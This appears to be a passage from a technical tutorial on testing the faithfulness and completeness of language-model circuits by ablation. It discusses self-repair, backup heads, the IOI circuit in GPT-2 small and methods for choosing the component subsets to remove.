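In the ten-head example, the same procedure reveals the backup heads once the primary heads are gone, and the voting heads once only four are left. Additive heads have the same effect throughout. An evaluator can therefore test heads one at a time in the intact model, remove a group, and test the remaining heads again. If some of them now have much larger effects, they were probably compensating for the missing group, or the score had been saturated.

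### Self-repair in a larger model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They did not establish whether the behaviour occurred beyond the case they studied. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

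McGrath and colleagues ablated entire attention layers and MLP blocks on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They scored the model by the logit of its top prediction minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For each ablation, they used replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. The effect varied considerably from one replacement to another, so they averaged over all 15.

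McGrath and colleagues first compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, even though removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. To find out why, they recorded the direct effects of all layers in a normal run and again after ablating one layer. Only later layers can respond to an ablation, so any change in their direct effects shows where the recovery comes from.

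In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the top prediction, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when it loses one. Many later MLP blocks had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

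McGrath and colleagues then measured this for every layer and prompt by adding up the changes in all later direct effects. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The recovery also grew with the loss. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in recovery across prompts. Later attention layers provided more of the recovery when earlier layers were ablated. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the recovery came from MLP blocks that lowered the logit less than before.

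This can put components in the wrong order of importance. Removing a component that contributes 2 causes a net drop of only 0.6 if 70% of its effect is restored, while removing one that contributes 1 and has no replacement causes a drop of 1. A ranking by single removals would place the second component above the first. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may be more robust to ablation, which would make such errors common. They add that recovery is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives automated searches some signal.

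McGrath and colleagues' results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that can work without them. They treated each attention layer as a single unit, so their experiments don't show which heads take over.

### Recovery without a replacement

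In the Hydra effect, another component replaces the removed one by contributing more. The MLP blocks instead stop counteracting a signal that is no longer there. McGrath and colleagues call this counteraction "erasure". Removing one component cannot distinguish these changes, but removing the later component as well can.

Suppose two models both score 10 when intact. In the first, a primary component contributes 2 and has a single backup that adds 1.6 when the primary is missing. In the second, a head also contributes 2, but a later MLP block normally subtracts 1.6 in response.

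| Removed | Model with a backup | Model with an opposing MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| The head | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| The later component | 10 | 11.6 |
| Both | 8 | 9.6 |

Removing the head lowers the score by 0.4 in each model. Removing both components lowers it by 2 in the first model, because no remaining component can perform the head's function, but still by only 0.4 in the second. The opposing block can also be identified by removing it alone, which raises the score.

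In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues describe a mechanism like the opposing block, in which an attention head lowers the logit of a word that earlier components have already promoted. Removing those components leaves the head with less to suppress, which could explain why the negative name movers in GPT-2 small became less negative. It would not explain why head 10.7 became positive, since a head with nothing to suppress should contribute about zero.

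*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes copy suppression's role in self-repair as conjectured. It lists *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) among earlier observations of self-repair in attention layers. Its experiments show that layers also oppose one another when nothing has been removed.

Researchers compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer in much of the network partly reversed what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity was around −0.2. If the two layers' output vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent in Microsoft's Phi models and in GPT-2, where the IOI circuit was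 found, so it cannot explain the results for that circuit.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in line with the scaling. At zero, which removes the output, the next layer could even write in the direction the missing output would have had. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that this reversal may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. The scaling result may matter more to an evaluator, because removing a layer can also remove some of the opposition to it, so the fall in the score may understate the layer's contribution.

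How much it does so for a given task is hard to predict. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer reverses some parts of the signal completely and strengthens others by about half, so we can't tell from the average of −0.2 what happens to the part that carries the answer.

The final normalisation can produce an apparent recovery even if no other component changes its output. Before the residual stream becomes logits, the model divides it by a measure of its size. Suppose ten units of logit difference reach the output and an evaluator removes a head that contributes two of them. If the removal also makes the residual stream vector 20% shorter, the model divides what remains by a number 20% smaller. The other eight units then become 8/0.8 = 10, so the removal seems to have had no effect.

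The opposite can happen if the removed output partly cancelled the rest of the stream. The vector then gets longer and every remaining contribution shrinks. Apart from the effect of any constant added during normalisation, rescaling alone changes the size of the logit difference but not its sign, so it doesn't affect accuracy. An evaluator can check for rescaling by using the intact run's scale to calculate every component's contribution in both runs. If the later components contribute the same amount in both, the recovery comes from rescaling.

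*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its many circuits for one task differ from backup behaviour because they are already active before any ablation. But it identifies each circuit by setting all edges outside it to zero, which could itself activate backups, just as the five backups in the ten-head example score 8 when tested alone. Direct effects in the unablated model would be better evidence, because a true backup contributes little there.

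### Three edges on one path

The same paper reports a much stranger result from removing edges as a group. The researchers compared IOI circuits from many searches in GPT-2 small and found 11 edges common to all of them. They then looked for the smallest subset of these that could still do the task and arrived at three edges, which form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the model chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

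The researchers next removed these edges from the otherwise intact model, again by setting them to zero. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so its accuracy was 100%. The last two columns show the results expected if the arrangement were simpler.

| Edges removed | Observed accuracy | If all three were needed | If any one were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | High | High |
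| Any one | 99.8–99.9% | Low | High |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% | Low | High |
| All three | 31.2% | Low | Low |

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that no single edge is indispensable. The first removals support this, but the model seems to require any two of the three edges. This is odd for edges on one path. If a signal had to travel along the whole path, removing one edge would stop it and removing a second would make no further difference. If the edges were substitutes, one should be enough.

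The edge into the first MLP block affects more than this path, because every later component can use that block's output. Removing it along with another edge might therefore combine two kinds of damage. This does not explain why removing the other two edges together also lowers accuracy, to 31.6%, since they affect only the value input of head 10.7 and its direct route to the output.

An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance. The task is a choice between two names, so a model with no information about which was right would get about 50%. A model that always preferred the first name would also get about 50%, because the dataset contains equal numbers of sentences in each order. The model without the three edges preferred the wrong name on more than two thirds of prompts. The paper describes this model as close to chance and does not explain the reversal in its discussion or technical appendices.

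Misleading information can produce this kind of reversal. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when the new outputs gave the wrong position for that name, and to −3.16 when they also gave the wrong identity. Setting edges to zero might mislead later components in a similar way, since it can give them inputs they never normally receive, but the experiment does not test this.

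The path may also work differently alone than it does in the intact model. Head 10.7 appears to be the negative name mover from the IOI study, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The path contains no edge into the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to all tokens. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the logit of "John" more, which favours the right answer, "Mary". In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and therefore works against the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the path's 86.7% accuracy alone is weak evidence of what those edges do in the intact model.

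Repeating the experiment with mean or resampling ablation would help, as would reporting logit differences, which might show damage from the single removals that does not show up in accuracy.

### Choosing groups and controls

Removing components in groups can reveal redundancy that removing them one at a time misses, but testing every group is infeasible. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Evaluators therefore have to choose which groups to test, for example heads with the same apparent function, similar attention patterns or large direct effects in the intact model.

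Removing the group gradually and recording the score at each step helps show how the components combine. An even decline suggests that their effects add, while a plateau followed by a sudden drop suggests a threshold. In the backup version of the ten-head example, if the primaries are removed first, the score falls by 0.4 for each of the first five removals and by 1.6 for each of the last five. If the backups are removed first, the score stays at 10 until they are all gone, then falls by 2 for each primary removed. Because the order of removal changes the result, evaluators should report the order they used and preferably try several.

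Removing many components can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the task, so the evaluator also needs to remove random groups with the same number of components from the same layers for comparison. Depth matters: McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, while very late layers had only direct effects of any appreciable size. The three name movers are in layers 9 and 10, while heads drawn at random from all of GPT-2 small would on average come from around the middle of the network. Any difference between the groups might therefore reflect depth instead of function.

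For the name movers, a matched group would have two heads from layer 9 and one from layer 10. Layer 9 has eight heads outside the circuit and layer 10 has six, which gives 28 × 6 = 168 possible groups. An evaluator could test them all and compare the results with the 5% drop from removing the name movers. If many groups cause a similar drop, the test provides little evidence that the name movers have a special role. Some groups may also contain undiscovered heads that do the same job, so any group whose removal causes an unusually large drop deserves further study.

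Such controls help avoid mistaking general damage for a task-specific effect, but a test that uses them can still miss redundancy. In the threshold vote, removing five of the ten heads doesn't change the result, so these heads look no more important than five idle ones. The difference appears only when enough heads are removed to leave fewer than four.

The comparison must also account for how the evaluator chose the group. Someone who tries 1,000 groups and reports the most damaging one should compare it with the most damaging of 1,000 random groups, since the worst of many will look damaging partly by chance. It is also better to choose the group using one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

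Sometimes no matched control exists. Wang and colleagues removed all eleven MLP blocks after the first, so those layers had no other MLP blocks to compare. Removing smaller groups of blocks and comparing groups of the same size would help show whether the blocks are interchangeable or do different jobs that each contribute a little.

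## Testing completeness by removing parts of the circuit

A completeness test removes the same group of components from the full model and from the circuit running alone, then compares the two scores. If the circuit omits components that can replace the removed ones, some removals should make the circuit fail at the task while the full model still performs it.

### Two parallel circuits joined by OR

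Wang and colleagues require the incompleteness score |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit. When K is empty, this score is the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also faithful.

They argue for the criterion using an imaginary model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that have no components in common. Each is a chain of components that fails if any one is missing. Suppose the score is 10 when at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. A researcher who finds only C₁ will see it score 10 alone, the same as the full model, and may stop looking. Removing K = C₁ from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 10. Removing a single component of C₁ has the same effect. A circuit with both chains passes the test, because after any removal it has the same working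 chains as the model.

Wang and colleagues doubt that training often produces exact copies. They expect more redundancy on a narrow task, because two parts of a model can do the same thing on IOI sentences and different things on other text. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most incompleteness in published circuits to OR arrangements of this kind. A faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR, so a search that favours small circuits tends to drop the others.

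### Components that only add

The test behaves very differently when components simply add to the score. Suppose each component v contributes a fixed amount a(v), positive or negative, and the model scores b with everything ablated:

F(S) = b + sum of a(v) over all v in S

For any subset K of the circuit, M∖K contains everything in C∖K plus the complement. The difference between the two scores is therefore

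F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) = sum of a(v) over all v outside C = F(M) − F(C).

The result does not depend on K. In the additive version of the ten-head example, a four-head circuit has a gap of 6 for all 16 subsets of its heads, so the faithfulness test alone is enough to find the gap.

The gap can depend on K only if the circuit interacts with its complement. If the complement adds the same amount whatever is left of the circuit, the gap is the same for every K, however the components inside the circuit interact.

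The constant gap can also be zero when components are missing. In the additive model with two opposing heads, the circuit of eight helpful heads matches the full model's score because the four heads it omits cancel out. They cancel whichever of the circuit's 256 subsets is removed, so the circuit passes the completeness test perfectly despite missing a third of the relevant heads.

For some interactions, removing subsets reveals no more than testing faithfulness does. If a task needs three heads and the circuit has only two of them, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 10 before any heads are removed. Removing either of the circuit's two heads lowers the model's score to 0 as well, which closes the gap. The subset test is most useful for components that can substitute for each other, because the gap is small at first and widens as the circuit loses components.

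The signed gap F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) is therefore more informative when compared with its value for the empty set. If the gap stays the same for many different K, the effects of the omitted components are probably additive. If it grows, those components are probably replacing what was removed. The evaluator should use the logit difference rather than accuracy, because the accuracy gap can vary with K even if the heads' effects are additive.

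### Seven of the ten voters

Suppose a researcher has found seven of the ten heads in the threshold vote, where any four are enough. The circuit and the model both score 10. The results of further removals depend only on how many heads K contains.

| Heads in K | Heads left in the circuit | Circuit's score | Heads left in the model | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 7 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 7 | 10 | 0 |
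| 4 to 6 | 3 to 1 | 0 | 6 to 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing up to three heads doesn't reveal the omission, because the circuit still has enough heads to produce the answer. Removing four to six does reveal it, because the circuit can no longer produce the answer but the model can, using the three heads that the researcher missed along with those that remain. Removing all seven doesn't reveal it, because the three missed heads can't produce the answer alone, so the model fails too. Some later papers, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "completeness" for a test that removes the whole circuit at once, which would miss the omission here.

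Of the circuit's 128 subsets, 35 contain four heads, 21 contain five and 7 contain six. That makes 63 subsets that expose the omission, or 49%. The same calculation for circuits of other sizes gives the following:

| Heads in the circuit | Heads missing | Subsets with a gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 94% | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 81% | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 66% | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 49% | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 33% | 10 |
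| 9 | 1 | 16% | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The largest gap is the same whether a circuit lacks one head or six, so it shows that something is missing but not how much. The share of subsets with a gap better indicates how much is missing, and an evaluator can estimate it by sampling subsets at random.

### Choosing K at random

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats completeness as the closest proxy for how differently a circuit behaves from the whole model, but calls it computationally intractable. Evaluators can test only a small sample of the 67 million subsets of a 26-head circuit. The simplest way to draw a subset K is to include each head independently with probability one half, which makes every subset equally likely.

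This works well for the seven-head circuit. Each draw has a 63/128 chance of revealing the omission, so the chance that ten draws all miss it is about 1 in 900.

Heads that the model cannot do without make random sampling much less effective. Suppose the model has five more heads, and losing any one of them reduces the score to 0. The circuit contains all five as well as seven of the ten voters. If K includes even one of the five, both the circuit and the model score 0 and there is no gap. K must therefore spare all five, which happens once in 32 draws, and also contain four to six voters. The probability falls to

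1/32 × 63/128 = 63/4096,

or about 1.5%. Ten draws would find the omission only about 14% of the time, and the evaluator would need 149 draws for a 90% chance. Drawing smaller sets helps a little. If each head enters K with a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.5, the chance per draw rises to 2.3%.

The IOI circuit probably has this problem to some degree. Of its 26 heads, 13 find the repeated name and steer attention away from it. A random K removes half of the circuit's heads on average and has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of sparing all 13 of these. Each may be dispensable alone, but losing several can lower both scores and leave less room for a gap between them.

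Finding small gaps on a few random subsets is therefore weak evidence of completeness. If ten random subsets all have small gaps, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of all subsets have large ones. A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, so more than 17 million of them could still have large gaps.

Random sampling works better when the gap grows gradually as more heads are removed. In the backup version of the ten-head example, a circuit containing only the five primaries scores 10, the same as the model. Removing a primary lowers the circuit's score by 2 but the model's by only 0.4, because a backup makes up the other 1.6. The gap is therefore 1.6 times the number of heads in K. It averages 4 over all subsets and is zero only for the empty set.

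### Removing a whole class

An evaluator who knows what the heads do can remove all the heads with the same function. In the primaries-only circuit, this means removing all five primaries. The circuit then scores 0 and the model scores 5 × 1.6 = 8, so the gap is 8, the largest that any K can produce. A random draw would pick that set with probability 1/32.

Class removal works here because the omitted heads can perform the task on their own. It fails in the threshold vote, where the seven known heads are all in one class and the three missing heads are too few to replace it. Removing the whole class reduces both scores to 0, so no gap shows. An evaluator can avoid this by removing the heads one at a time and recording both scores at each step. The gap would then appear after the fourth removal and disappear after the seventh.

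The method also depends on how the evaluator groups components into classes. If the model can compensate for losing one class but not for losing parts of two, removing one class at a time will not reveal this.

### Searching greedily

A greedy search starts with an empty K and repeatedly adds the head that produces the largest gap. For the primaries-only circuit, each step adds 1.6 to the gap, which reaches its maximum of 8 after five steps.

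In the threshold vote, the gap stays at zero for the first three removals, so all the candidates tie. If the search stops when no candidate increases the gap, it returns the empty set and the circuit appears complete. If it breaks ties at random and continues, it succeeds at the fourth step, because removing any fourth voter creates a gap of 10.

Carrying on is less reliable when the circuit also holds the five indispensable heads. Removing one of those produces no gap either, so the search can easily choose one by accident in the first three steps, after which both scores stay at 0. The chance of choosing three voters in a row is

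7/12 × 6/11 × 5/10 = 16%.

A four-step run compares 12 + 11 + 10 + 9 = 42 sets. The same number of random sets would find the omission 48% of the time. Greedy search is efficient when each removal brings some improvement, but it can be worse than random sampling when several heads must be removed before anything changes.

At each step of their search, Wang and colleagues drew a random group of candidates, ten for the full IOI circuit and five for the naive one, and chose the best of the group. They ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the largest gaps, including sets from intermediate steps.

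Wang and colleagues describe "best" in two different ways. In the main text, the search maximises the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in the appendix chooses the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. These rules can select very different sets. In the 12-head example, removing an indispensable head reduces the circuit's score from 10 to 0, so the appendix's rule would favour these heads from the first step and find no gap. If Wang and colleagues used that rule, a search that maximised the gap might have found even larger gaps than they report.

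### Results for the two IOI circuits

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by removing ten random subsets of heads, each class of heads, and the sets from the greedy search, one at a time. They ran the same tests on the 13-head naive circuit.

| Choice of K | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Gap of 0.46 | Gap of 0.1 |
| Random subsets | Small gaps | Model scores much higher than the circuit |
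| Whole classes | Small gaps | Model scores much higher than the circuit |
| Greedy search | Gaps up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

The random and class removals correct the misleading result of the faithfulness test, in which the naive circuit did better than the full circuit. The clearest example is removing the three name movers, which leaves the naive circuit with no head to copy a name to the output. The full model still has a logit difference of about 3.4 because of self-repair, and the full circuit can also recover because it contains the backup heads.

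How well the circuit recovers is less clear. In Wang and colleagues' minimality experiments, the full circuit scores 2.11 without its name movers, while the model scores 3.4 without them, a sizeable gap of about 1.3. But the whole circuit scores 2.62 in these experiments, rather than the 3.10 that the faithfulness result implies, so the set-ups may differ. Relative to 2.62, the gap was already 0.94 before the removal, and removing the name movers widened it by only about 0.3. This suggests that the backups in the circuit account for most of the recovery.

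The greedy search, however, showed that the full circuit is incomplete by the paper's own criterion. The largest gap it found was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score of 3.56. (The intact circuit also recovers 87% of that score, but this is a coincidence.)

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) argues that randomly sampling K is an unreliable way to estimate completeness, and Chen and colleagues repeat this criticism. The IOI results support it, since ten random subsets revealed no serious problem in a circuit where a greedy search found one. But the random subsets did distinguish the full circuit from the naive one, which the greedy search could not do. Random sampling can also distinguish the four-head and nine-head circuits in the threshold vote, which have the same largest gap but very different shares of failing subsets.

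Unless a removal makes the circuit favour the wrong answer, the model's score can't exceed the circuit's by more than the score the model has left after that removal. An incomplete circuit can get close to this limit if it relies heavily on a part for which the model has a substitute. Large greedy gaps for both IOI circuits therefore don't mean that both are equally incomplete.

### What the greedy sets prove

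The completeness criterion covers every subset of a circuit, so one subset with a large gap refutes the claim that the circuit is complete, even if nobody understands that subset. But the subset contains only heads in the circuit and does not identify the missing heads.

Wang and colleagues found their greedy sets hard to interpret because most mixed heads from several classes. They list four:

| Set | Name movers | Negative name movers | Induction heads | Previous token heads | Others |
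|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6, 9.9 | – | 5.5, 5.8 | 2.2 | – |
| 2 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 5.8 | 4.11 | 8.6 (S-inhibition) |
| 3 | – | 10.7 | 5.5 | 2.2, 4.11 | – |
| 4 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 (duplicate token), 11.2 (backup) |

All four sets contain at least one induction head and one previous token head. These two classes work together on one of the circuit's routes for detecting the repeated name. The model may have other heads, missing from the circuit, that can carry this signal when part of the route is removed. But four sets is a small sample, and the pattern could also arise if the search tends to select heads with large effects on the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the study of these sets to future work.

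A more serious objection is that the gap might reflect the amount of ablation rather than a missing mechanism. Running the IOI circuit alone already sets the outputs of 118 heads to their reference values, and the greedy sets add another four to seven. Later components then receive combinations of inputs that never occur in normal use. This general disruption might make the circuit fail, while the full model, with only the four to seven heads ablated, still works.

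Gao and Gao found that the choice of reference value can stop the test from distinguishing a good circuit from an arbitrary one. In their invented-label task, they replaced the outputs of about a thousand heads at the position that produces the answer. When they used averages over ordinary text as the reference, the model's margin fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79 if they kept their circuit's heads, −0.83 if they kept a random set of the same size, and −0.82 if they kept no heads. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts.

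They then used outputs from other task prompts with the same pair of labels. A slightly larger version of the circuit now kept a margin of 0.67 out of 1.14, compared with 0.16 for a random set of components of about the same size.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, reject the claim that zero ablation takes a model too far from activations it could really produce. They consider it the strictest way to remove a component, because averages and outputs from other prompts can retain traces of the original information. Their concern about values too close to the original is reasonable, but Gao and Gao's results show that a distant value can make the comparison meaningless, so strictness alone is a poor reason to choose a reference value. An evaluator who finds a large gap should repeat the test for the same K with a second reference value.

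The IOI results give some reason to think the amount of ablation isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues ablated heads using averages over closely matched sentences, and the circuit still worked with 118 heads ablated. The random subsets removed about 13 more heads on average, more than any of the four listed greedy sets, yet produced only small gaps. This comparison isn't decisive, because some random removals may have disabled the model too. A better control would use random sets of the same size as the greedy ones, preferably sets that lower the model's score by a similar amount.

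### Later subset tests

Later papers that ran subset tests used few subsets or didn't state how many. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) tested a circuit in Llama-7B for recalling which object is in a given box. It measured accuracy after removing each of ten random subsets and each of the circuit's four functional groups.

| Heads removed | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Gap |
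|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random subsets (average) | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 40 value fetchers | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 7 position transmitters | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 20 position detectors | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 structure readers | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The paper concludes that the circuit is not perfectly complete, and suggests that the model has other heads for the task, possibly including backups. The random subsets provide little evidence about this, because removing them nearly disabled both the model and the circuit. The average gap between the two could therefore hardly have been larger than 0.11, however many heads the circuit was missing.

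The position transmitters give clearer evidence, because without those seven heads the model still answered 23% of prompts correctly, while the circuit answered almost none. Without the 20 position detectors, both the model and the circuit failed, so the gap between them was small. This shows that the rest of the model could not replace those heads, but the gap would also be small if the circuit lacked heads that depend on them. Measuring accuracy also makes all five gaps harder to interpret, because a small additive difference in the margin could be enough to make the circuit fail where the model sometimes succeeds.

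*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition in Gemma-2 9B. After examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the model should complete "3+3=" with 7. The proposed circuit has 18 attention heads. The researchers ablated heads by replacing their outputs with those from ordinary addition prompts. They scored the logit for the ordinary answer minus the logit for the off-by-one answer, so lower scores are better. The model scored −1.26 and the circuit 0.56, compared with 7.17 for the model on ordinary addition. By this measure, the circuit recovered 78.4% of the effect.

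The researchers then tried randomly chosen sets, greedily chosen sets and whole classes, though their account of the test doesn't give the number of sets. For most sets, the model did slightly better at off-by-one addition than the circuit, and the two scores rose and fell together. The researchers call the circuit "partially complete". Removing either all six heads that apply the extra "+1" or the eight heads that supply those six with information made both the model and the circuit go back to ordinary addition. The rest of the model therefore had no effective replacement for either class.

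This pattern resembles the additive case, in which omitted heads cause a similar gap for every K. Another experiment in the paper supports this interpretation. The researchers added each outside head to the circuit individually and found six that raised its score by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points each. These gains sum to 13.2 points. Adding all six heads together raised the score by 10.6 points, from 78.4% to 89%, so most of their individual effects added up.

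### Finding the missing heads

Adding outside heads one at a time works when their contributions add, but it can miss substitutes. In the seven-head threshold circuit, adding any of the three missing voters leaves the score at 10. The evaluator can reveal these voters by first removing a set K that opens a gap between the circuit's score and the full model's. With four voters removed, the circuit has three left and scores 0, and adding any one of the missing heads raises the score to 10. K should be the smallest set that opens a gap, because with five voters removed the circuit would need two more heads and no single addition would help.

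An evaluator could apply the same procedure to the greedy IOI sets by removing one set from the circuit, then adding each of the 118 outside heads in turn to see which ones restore the score. If only a few heads do, and they attend to the names in a way that fits the task, they are good candidates for the missing part of the circuit. If many unrelated heads each restore a little of the score, the large gap is more likely to come from general disruption. If no single head helps, the evaluator could try pairs or larger groups, since the missing heads may depend on one another.

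## Removing the whole circuit and searching for another

Because testing many subsets of a circuit takes a lot of compute, many recent papers use a single test instead. The test ablates the whole circuit and checks whether the rest of the model can still do the task. If it can, the model has another way of producing the behaviour, using components outside the circuit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this test completeness and scores it as

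(F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, because the rest of the model then does no better than a fully ablated one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the complement's accuracy and calls the result necessity. "Complement test" is a clearer name, since the test differs both from removing subsets and from removing single components.

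### What a failing complement rules out

In the threshold vote, where any four of the ten heads are enough, the result depends only on how many heads are outside the circuit.

| Heads in the circuit | Circuit's score | Heads in the complement | Complement's score | Complement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | Fails |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Fails |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Passes |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

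A six-head circuit fails the complement test because the four remaining heads can still produce the answer. A seven-head circuit passes, although the three heads it leaves out contribute exactly as much as the others. All 120 possible seven-head circuits are faithful and pass the complement test.

Passing therefore means that no sufficient set of components remains outside the circuit. This is a weaker condition than the circuit containing every component that contributes. If adding a component never lowers the score, passing also means that every other faithful circuit shares at least one component with the tested one. A faithful circuit that shared none would lie entirely in the complement, so the complement would work too.

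A circuit can pass this test while omitting interchangeable heads if they all depend on a component that the circuit includes. Suppose a model scores 10 when head G and at least one of ten other heads are present, and 0 otherwise. The circuits {G, head 1} and {G, head 2} each score 10 alone. Removing either circuit also removes G, so the rest of the model scores 0. Both circuits pass, although each omits nine of the ten interchangeable heads.

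The test works better when the omitted components can do the task alone or when their effects add. In the backup version, a circuit of the five primaries leaves a complement that scores 8, which reveals the backups in one experiment. In the additive version, a seven-head circuit leaves a complement that scores 3, or 30% of the full score, matching the share of heads the circuit lacks. Measuring accuracy instead would hide these three heads. They are too few to overcome the earlier lean of 3.5 towards the wrong answer, so the complement's accuracy is zero and the circuit appears to contain everything.

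### A search that avoids edges already found

A researcher can look for alternatives more directly by rerunning the search and discouraging it from choosing the same edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this with DiscoGP, a search method from Yu and colleagues. DiscoGP gives each edge e a trainable number l_e, which a sigmoid function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1 representing how likely the search is to keep the edge. During training, the method adds random noise, samples a keep-or-remove value for each edge, and runs the model with the removed edges set to zero. It then adjusts the l_e values by gradient descent.

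The original method balances three goals: performing the task, using few edges, and completeness. The new version adds a penalty for overlap:

L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap(R)

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · sum of σ(l_e) over all edges e in R

Here E is the set of all edges and R is the set that an earlier search selected. The sparsity term has the same form but covers every edge. The penalty for keeping a new edge is therefore λ_s/|E|, and the penalty for keeping one from R is (λ_s + λ_o)/|E|. If the two weights are equal, the penalty is twice as large for a reused edge, so the search should keep a reused edge only if it is hard to replace.

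On IOI in GPT-2 small, this procedure found two subgraphs that can do the task with all other edges set to zero. The paper calls such subgraphs sheaves.

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The subgraphs share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found subgraphs that overlapped by 18.5% and also reached 100% accuracy. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement, the penalised pairs overlapped by 5–11% and had accuracies between 91% and 100%.

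The two subgraphs share twice as many edges as chance would produce, even though the search penalised every shared edge. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 of the graph's 32,491 edges. The subgraphs are much more alike in the heads and MLP blocks they use. They include 68% and 73% of the nodes, with an overlap of 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets. They are better described as different wirings of largely the same components than as separate sets of components.

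The researchers then ran the penalised search 20 times. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. The number of common edges fell from 213 after two runs to 25 after ten and 11 after sixteen, then stayed at 11 for the last four. Random sets as large as these subgraphs would essentially never share a single edge across 20 draws, and the 11 common edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. The researchers conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, but these results seem to show a small one with many interchangeable additions, at least for this search method and task.

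### Why the complement fails

The complement of A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, or 93%. B alone has perfect accuracy, but the complement's accuracy is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. B may depend on the 96 edges removed along with A, or the complement may contain edges that interfere with B. About 30,000 edges could interfere, because running B alone had set nearly all of the complement's other edges to zero.

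The evidence for the shared edges is fairly strong. The 11 common edges include the three-edge path whose removal from the intact model lowered accuracy to 31%. Removing that path from the subgraphs already found lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, it no longer found a subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. A and B therefore probably both use this path, at least in part. If so, deleting A disables the model just as deleting head G did in the example above, and the complement would fail even if no edge interfered.

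Interference probably also contributes, because missing information alone would not lower accuracy to 31%, which is far below chance. Two further runs could separate the causes.

| Edges left running | If B needs the shared edges | If other edges interfere with B |
|---|---|---|
| B without the 96 shared edges | Fails | Works |
| The complement of A plus the 96 shared edges | Works | Fails |

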